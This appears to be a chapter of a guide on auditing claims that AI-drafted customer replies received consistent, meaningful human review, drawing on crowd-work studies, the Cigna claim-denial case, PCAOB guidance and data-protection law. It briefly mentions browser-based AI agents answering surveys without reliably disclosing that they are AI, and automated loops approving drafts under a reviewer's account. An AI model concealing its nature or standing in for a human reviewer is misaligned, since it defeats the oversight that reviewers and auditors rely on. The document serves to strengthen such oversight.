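People sometimes hand such work to a model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 paid participants about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The share who appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on one online task marketplace, Prolific, to over 80% on another, Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are estimates from signs such as pasted text, since nobody knew for certain which answers involved AI. All the participants had approval rates above 98% for their earlier work, so a good record did not guarantee unaided answers.

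Crowd workers were already using language models to do their tasks in the early days of ChatGPT. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that about a third of 161 Prolific workers had used a model to summarise scientific abstracts. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the researchers asked some of them not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, which is harder to paste into a chatbot. The estimated share using a model fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it when asked, so a reviewer's signed declaration of having worked unaided is weak evidence.

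In a survey of 155 researchers, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, found that 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-generated ones. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

These studies concern paid online tasks, mostly written answers from strangers, rather than employees' approvals. Employees have a manager and a job to lose, so the company can't apply these percentages to its own queue. But the studies show that a model can write the answers submitted from a real person's account. This would be harder to spot in a review queue. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers mentioned an AI-like writing style, which a click on "approve" doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice labels.

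### Records of who used the account

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether B personally approved draft 417 at 10:42. The auditor would first check that the account belongs to one named employee whose identity the company has verified, and that nobody else knows the password. If the account is a shared login such as "support-team", the auditor can't tell from the log which person decided, or whether any person did. Even if the account is personal, an identity check from B's first week isn't evidence of who used it months later.

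Login records help establish who was using an account. They should include when the session started, the device, and any second check such as a security key. The auditor can compare them with the staff rota to find sign-offs made from B's account while B was on holiday, which would need an explanation. However, B may have logged in at 09:00 and left the desk by 10:42, or a program may have been running in the open session. For replies that promise large sums, the company could require B to touch a security key when approving them. This would be good evidence that somebody was present, but not that they had read the reply.

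Programs should have their own accounts, so that the log attributes automatic approvals to the program and not to B. The auditor should ask for a list of every password, key or token that lets software act under a reviewer's name. The log should also distinguish decisions made on the review page from those a program sends through the tool's programming interface. If an engineer had connected an automatic approval loop to B's account through that interface, the log could reveal it.

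A decision made on the review page may not be a person's, because AI agents can now operate a web browser. Xu and Malkin tested several agents on surveys. The agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people, but their behaviour varied, so an auditor can't rely on agents to disclose that they are AI.

### Records of what the reviewer saw and did

The auditor also needs to know which text B approved. The AI system might have rewritten draft 417 after B opened it, or an engineer might have changed a template. The log should store the text on B's screen, or its hash, which changes if the text does. If the hash of the approved reply differs from that of the reply the customer received, B didn't approve the text the company sent. A matching hash is evidence that the software displayed that text to B, but B may not have read it. The log should also identify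 the customer's message, the order details and the version of the refund policy that were on the screen.

Next, the log should record when B opened each draft. If B's account approved 200 drafts but opened only 140, nobody read the other 60 in full, unless the list displays whole replies. An "opened" entry is much weaker evidence that someone did read a draft, because tools such as Langfuse show the next item as soon as a reviewer completes one.

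As with the Amazon A2I records, the time spent on a draft can rule out a full reading but can't prove one. It also doesn't reliably show whether someone used AI. In the crowd-work experiment with 720 people, workers who admitted using a model finished about 22% faster overall, but the difference was not statistically significant where the researchers had made copying harder. Velutharambath and colleagues consider very fast completion a good sign of low effort, whatever its cause.

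Edits and written reasons can be more informative. Suppose B rejects draft 417 with the note "bought five weeks ago, limit is 30 days". Whoever wrote that had compared the draft with the order and the policy. The note "looks fine" on 190 approvals shows very little. But a model can also write a specific reason, so even a good note is evidence that the draft was checked, not that a person checked it. Reviewers also approve most drafts without editing them, so the company would get reasons for those approvals only if it required them.

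Finally, the auditor should check whether B could have rejected a draft. This means confirming that B's account had permission to do so and tracing some rejected drafts to see what happened to them. If the software returned them unchanged to the queue until somebody approved them, the reviewers could delay a reply but not stop it. Managers can also weaken reviewers' authority to reject, for example by setting a target of 100 approvals an hour or criticising E for rejecting too many drafts. Written authority to reject is necessary for meaningful approval, but a reviewer who has it may never use it.

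### How one action becomes many sign-offs

Many review tools let a reviewer approve drafts in bulk. B could tick 50 drafts and press "approve" once, and the software might then write 50 entries, each with B's account, a draft number, a decision and a time. Anyone counting the entries would find 50 sign-offs, although B acted only once and may not have opened any of the drafts.

Averages can hide this. If B spent 90 seconds on each of 150 drafts and then 10 seconds on a batch of 50, the average is still about 68 seconds per sign-off. The median is 90 seconds, which looks even better. The auditor should therefore ask for the full event log, not just a summary or a list of decisions, and look for:

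- Groups of approvals with the same time, or with the same request number if the software stores one.
- Approvals of drafts that the account never opened.
- A difference between the number of sign-offs and the number of separate actions, which here would be 200 and 151.

Bulk approval also raises agreement. Suppose both reviewers approved 100 of the company's 200 double-reviewed drafts in batches, and all 16 disagreements were among the other 100. The reviewers then agreed on 100% of the batch approvals and 84% of the drafts they handled individually. The company should report the two rates separately because the overall figure of 92% describes neither group.

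Bulk approval has good uses. For example, B might open and read 50 one-line acknowledgements and then approve them together. The log would then contain 50 opening times, but the company should still describe this as one approval of 50 drafts.

Other functions create sign-offs in a similar way. A reviewer may be able to approve "all similar items", including ones that have not arrived yet, or the software may approve any draft that nobody rejects within an hour. The log should attribute such approvals to the rule and name the person who set it up, and the company should not count them as human decisions.

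### A person clicked, or a person examined: the Cigna case

A verified person who operated the account may not have examined anything. That possibility is central to a dispute over the PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. It approves payment if the two match under Cigna's policy, and otherwise the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors, who can sign a denial.

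In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal Cigna documents about this process. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

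Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the reported number of denials provides a rough check that does not depend on it. According to a company spreadsheet that ProPublica described, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received at most about 9.5 seconds on average. This assumes that the spreadsheet is accurate and counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

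Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that Cigna later sent four objections to the article, none about the 1.2-second figure. On its website, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors review those with mismatched codes, and that the software does not use AI. The case is therefore about people signing off on software decisions in general rather than AI outputs.

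In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, Cigna called the figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

Cigna did not include the patient's full medical records in that list, so the dispute is partly about what the doctors were supposed to examine. A doctor who knows the policy might need only a few seconds to confirm that two codes don't match, but would need longer to judge whether a particular patient needed a test. An auditor can interpret time records only if the company has said what a reviewer must look at before deciding. For draft 417, the reviewer would have to look at the customer's message, the order date, the refund policy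 and the reply.

The time spent also does not show whether the denials were correct. A denial can follow the policy even if nobody examined the claim. But ProPublica described a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, but an outside doctor then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't establish an error rate, but here two reviewers at the same company agreed on a decision that an independent reviewer overturned.

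Policyholders filed the lawsuit in California in 2023, and it was still unresolved in August 2026. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs and the policyholders' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. He allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) to continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links that decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

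By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and both sides were still gathering evidence, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and one of its main witnesses was due to testify in October. The two sides proposed to argue from October 2026 to March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided what the doctors examined or how long they spent on each claim.

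## Auditing a claim of consistent human review

Auditors of company accounts have long had to decide how much a signature on a review proves. A manager who signs a comparison of last month's spending with the budget may have spent an hour asking questions or a few seconds glancing at the total. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, gives detailed advice on telling the two apart, and much of it can be adapted to an AI review queue.

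### What financial auditors want besides a signature

US law requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor check their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of published accounts. Many of these controls are reviews by managers. PCAOB staff inspected 309 audits and found 46 in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion on the controls, and poor testing of managers' reviews was a frequent fault. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) therefore warned auditors that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

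The auditor should pick some occasions on which the manager did the review. For each one, the auditor finds out how the manager identified and investigated unusual figures, what the manager concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors. The auditor also considers whether the manager had the competence and authority to do the review.

In the alert's worked example, managers at four branches compare each month's expenses with the forecast and the previous year. They investigate differences above a set threshold and discuss them with the chief financial officer. The auditor asks whether the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error. For selected months, the auditor obtains the figures the manager used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. For draft 417, an auditor would collect the customer's message, the order date and the refund policy, decide whether to approve the reply,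 and then ask B what B had checked.

The alert lists six factors that affect a review's precision, which is roughly how well it can catch errors that matter. One is consistency of performance, since a review people do routinely is generally more precise than one they do occasionally. This factor concerns whether the review happens every time, and the company's rotation is evidence that it does. But two people who review every draft can still apply different rules.

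The alert is advice from staff, whereas the PCAOB's *AS 2201* is a binding standard. It ranks four tests by the evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and redoing the review. Asking people is never enough alone. A control can be effective despite an occasional lapse, and auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works. (Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change a paragraph on planning and add a new one, but leave these passages alone.)

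These documents apply to AI review only by analogy. The PCAOB wrote them for errors large enough to mislead investors, and neither sets a level of agreement that reviewers should reach. But an auditor of AI review can use the same method of choosing particular reviews and finding out what happened in them.

The method can also create a lot of work. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, interviewed accounting staff at eight public companies and the companies' auditors. Most of the staff thought the law had improved financial reporting, but they complained that auditors kept asking for more documentation of reviews, with little benefit. The staff have an interest in this question because they have to produce the documents, and groups representing auditors and finance executives funded the research. Still, if a company required a written justification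 for each of 940 approvals, reviewers might just write "looks fine" every time. The company would probably learn more by examining 60 approvals closely.

### What the law asks of human review

Some laws require human review or treat decisions differently if a person took part. These laws concern risky AI systems or decisions with serious effects, so they are unlikely to cover a reply about a returned kettle, but they could cover the same queue if it handled job applications or loans.

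Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system "effectively" while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide.

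Article 14 requires something similar to double review for remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If an auditor calculated agreement only from the identifications that the organisation acted on, the result would be 100%, because the rule requires both people to confirm each one. The auditor would also need the cases in which one person refused to confirm.

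These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with certain exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It does not mention consistency. In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised European guidance on how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely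 assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Under this reading, it is a reason for suspicion if all reviewers approve every output in a queue.

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can make many such decisions, but they must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These rules took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

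According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a "meaningful" review requires that the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, take account of the relevant information, understand the system and have the power to alter the outcome. Reviewing a queue of decisions after the fact therefore does not count. The reviewer should do all this for every decision about a person, so the organisation can't review only a sample, although an auditor can sample the reviews afterwards. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

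When the ICO examined automated hiring tools, most employers said that their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. It wants involvement to be consistent, meaning that every applicant gets a real review. Whether two managers would choose the same applicants is a separate question. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists more consistent decisions among the benefits of automation, so consistency alone is little evidence that a person was involved.

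California adopted regulations on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology must comply by January 1, 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions, such as hiring and lending, in which software replaces or substantially replaces a person. They do not cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

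| Law | Must reviewers decide alike? | Must a person be involved? | What counts as involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, except when two people must confirm a biometric identification | Yes, for high-risk systems | Effective oversight, with the power to override |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, unless an exception applies | Active assessment, according to regulators |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No | Often optional, but safeguards apply without it | Meaningful involvement in each decision |
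| California's regulations | No | Optional, but other duties apply without it | Informed analysis, with authority to change the decision |

None of these laws sets a minimum agreement rate or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company can't use 92% agreement to show that it complies with any of them.

### Stating the claim

Suppose the company publishes this sentence about its September work: "Human review of our AI-drafted replies was consistent." Before opening the log, the auditor should ask whether this means that someone reviewed every reply, that all five reviewers applied the same standard, or that their standard stayed the same throughout the month. The company should also say which replies the claim covers and what result would make it false. It should do so before seeing the results, because otherwise it can always choose a threshold that it passes.

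The next table sets out the evidence for the claims a company might make.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply had an approval before it went out | A comparison of all sent replies with the log | A list of approvals |
| Reviewers received similar work | Assignment records, including skipped and reassigned drafts | Equal totals |
| Reviewers decide alike | Separate decisions on a random sample of live drafts, with agreement on rejections, a named coefficient and its interval | Percent agreement, or equal approval rates |
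| Reviewers catch faulty replies | Seeded errors, and experts' checks of real replies | High agreement |
| The named person made the decision | Login records, staff rotas and a list of programs with access | The account name in the log |
| The person examined the reply | Records of what the person opened, specific reasons, and the person's own explanation | Time spent on the page |
| A rejection stops the reply | A test rejection, followed through the system | A written policy |
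| Human involvement was meaningful in law | Evidence of examination, competence and authority for each decision | An average across the queue |

Under AS 2201, an auditor should not rely on tests by people who lack objectivity, however competent they are. The company should therefore not have the reviewer rotation audited by the manager who designed it and reports its results to the board.

### Checking the log and the assignments

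The auditor needs the complete log, including rejections, skipped drafts, changed decisions and entries made by programs. An export from the review tool may leave some of these out. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors relying on reports without testing the query that selected the data. In a review log, a query for "completed reviews" might omit drafts that expired in the queue, and the spreadsheet would give no sign that they were missing.

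The best check uses a source outside the review tool. The auditor can take every AI-drafted reply that the company's mail server sent in September and look for a matching approval. The auditor should start from the emails because starting from the approvals would never turn up an email that nobody approved. This check still misses drafts that disappeared before sending, so the auditor should also compare the review log with the AI system's own list of drafts.

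The log should contain enough detail for the auditor to reconstruct a decision. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, distinguishes an ordinary log from an audit record, which has rules about access, storage and protection against alteration. If managers of the team being audited can edit old entries, the auditor needs a copy stored where those managers can't access it.

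Next, the auditor checks which outputs reached reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, concludes that human oversight depends partly on this routing, as well as on the reviewers' competence. Suppose the AI system wrote 1,150 replies and an engineer set 150 "simple" ones to go out automatically. The company could accurately describe its review of the other 1,000 and still mislead customers who assume a person checked every reply.

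The auditor should then compare each draft's assigned reviewer with the one who decided, and count the drafts that people skipped, passed to someone else or reviewed again after rewriting. For the 200 drafts chosen for double review, the auditor should separately check the random selection, which the company should be able to produce as it stood before the reviews. If the company later dropped 15 "unclear" drafts from the sample, the agreement figure may reflect those omissions more than the reviewers' consistency.

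### Recalculating agreement and testing sign-offs

The auditor should recalculate agreement from the reviewers' separate first decisions, before any discussion or tie-break. In the company's case, this gives the reported 184 matches in 200 drafts. It also shows that reviewers matched on only a third of rejections and that alpha is 0.29, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.54, which the company left out.

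The auditor next examines individual sign-offs, usually in a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 60 sent replies at random and finds a sign-off for every one. If 5% of all sent replies had no sign-off, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of sent replies lack a sign-off.

Under that limit, if the company sent 940 replies, as many as 44 could have gone out without a sign-off. If one of the 60 sampled replies had lacked a sign-off, the limit would have risen to nearly 8%. To lower it to 1% for a very long log, the auditor would need a sample of 299 replies with no exceptions. These figures assume a random sample, so they don't apply if a manager picks 60 tidy examples.

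A log with no missing sign-offs is not evidence that the reviews were good. A program can check the whole log for missing sign-offs, so the auditor's time is better spent on checks that can't be automated.

The most useful check is whether a competent person would have made the same decision. For each sampled reply, a policy expert sees what the reviewer saw, but not the reviewer's decision, and decides whether to approve it. The auditor then asks the reviewer about a few cases, such as why they thought a customer was entitled to a refund. The reviewer may not remember one approval out of 200, so a vague answer is weak evidence of carelessness. If the reviewer clearly explains a refund rule that is wrong, that is much stronger evidence of a problem.

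Even if the expert found no faulty replies, that would prove little about the reviewers. If 10 of the 940 sent replies were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain none of them about half the time. And if the sent replies really were good, the reviewers might be excellent, or the AI system might rarely make mistakes. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that they can't infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, and must test the control directly.

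An auditor can test human review directly by rejecting a proposed action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action through approval and the steps after it, to see whether a rejection blocks every route and whether an edited action needs fresh approval. The author's approval queue failed this audit, although it was meant to reserve certain decisions for people. The auditor should run the test on a copy of the system or with a harmless message, because if the block fails in the live system, the test could send a bad reply to a customer.

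### Checking seeded errors, identity and activity

Before accepting the result of the company's seeded-error test, the auditor should check how the company ran it, including who chose the errors, whether reviewers could recognise them, and whether rejections counted only when the reason was right. If the company has never run such a test, the auditor can arrange one. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Under the toolkit, organisations should also log each time a reviewer overrides the AI system, with the reason.

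The number of overrides is useful only when compared with the AI system's error rate. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a person who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing, "whatever the process document says". This goes a little too far for a short record, since someone who checks 20 drafts may not see a faulty one. But at a 5% fault rate, about ten of 200 drafts would be expected to be faulty, and a record with no rejections would need an explanation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates, because frequent corrections do not always mean good oversight either.

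The auditor must test identity and activity separately, using login records, staff rotas, the list of programs with access and the full event log.

The auditor should also check that reviewers had a real chance to prevent harm. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, counts oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the consequence. For example, a reviewer may be able to reject an implausible final answer but not to see that the system left out a document at an earlier step. In the company's queue, a reviewer who can't see the order date can't catch a late refund.

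The evidence for these recent recommendations is limited. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for AI applications, notes that independent evaluations of oversight methods have mostly used simulated conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also found no strong evidence for human approval steps. The tests can reveal an obvious weakness in a particular queue, but nobody has shown that a queue that passes them all will prevent a given share of harmful outputs.

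### What the audit of the example queue finds

Suppose the auditor carries out all these steps for the company's 1,000 drafts and finds that the log is complete, every sent reply has an approval, and each reviewer received 200 drafts with a similar mix of topics.

Reviewer E rejected 30 drafts, while the other four reviewers rejected between 6 and 9 each. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large. Policy experts then reread all 60 rejected drafts without knowing who had rejected them. They found faults in 12 of E's 30 and in 28 of the other 30.

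E found 12 faulty drafts, while the others found an average of 7 each. E may be slightly better at spotting faults, but chance could explain a difference of that size. E differed more on sound drafts, rejecting 18 while the other four rejected only 2 between them. Customers whose drafts went to E were much more likely to wait for an unnecessary rewrite, and which customers those were depended only on the rotation.

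The agreement data do not support the claim either. Even the upper bound of alpha's interval is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The company would have needed a good reason to choose a lower threshold in advance.

Reviewers caught 80% of the seeded errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound replies. These rates are reasonable evidence that the reviewers, as a group, were reading the replies and could recognise many faults, but some real faults probably reached customers.

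To check who made the approvals, the auditor compares 60 randomly chosen approvals with login records, security keys and staff rotas. All 60 match a session that the named reviewer opened during a shift, and the full log contains no approvals sent by programs. This is good evidence that the named reviewers were using their own accounts, although up to about 5% of all approvals could still fail the same check. However, the activity records show that reviewers approved 30 refund replies without opening the customer's order, so they could not have checked the purchase date unless it also appeared in the message.

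### Two ways to write the conclusion

An organisation that wants to sound reassuring might publish this:

> All 1,000 AI-drafted replies received consistent human review. Five trained reviewers worked in strict rotation and agreed with one another 92% of the time, which confirms the accuracy of our process.

The rotation and the 92% are real, but neither can show that reviewers shared a standard or decided correctly. Calling the review "consistent" obscures E's rejections. "Human review" also suggests that someone examined every reply, but the 30 unopened orders contradict this, at least for refunds.

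The audit would support a longer and less flattering statement:

> In September, our log recorded a decision on each of 1,000 AI-drafted replies, and we sent no reply without an approval. We cannot say that our reviewers applied the same standard. One reviewer rejected 15% of drafts, and the other four rejected 3% to 4.5%. When two reviewers separately judged a random sample of 200 drafts, they made the same decision on 92%, but only a third of rejections matched (alpha 0.29, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.54). In a separate test, reviewers caught 48 of 60 planted errors and wrongly rejected 3 of 60 sound replies. All 60 approvals we checked against login records and staff rotas matched the named reviewer. Reviewers approved 30 refund replies without opening the customer's order.

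Readers can check each sentence, and none of them uses agreement as evidence of accuracy or identity. The company could add its plans, such as showing the order date beside every refund reply and deciding with E and the others which faults justify a rejection.

The statement covers only September. If the company changes its AI model, refund policy or reviewers in October, the September figures no longer describe the current queue. Under AS 2201, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. For this queue, that would mean planting new errors and drawing a new random sample each time, since reviewers who remember last year's 60 planted errors could catch them all without being any better at finding new ones.
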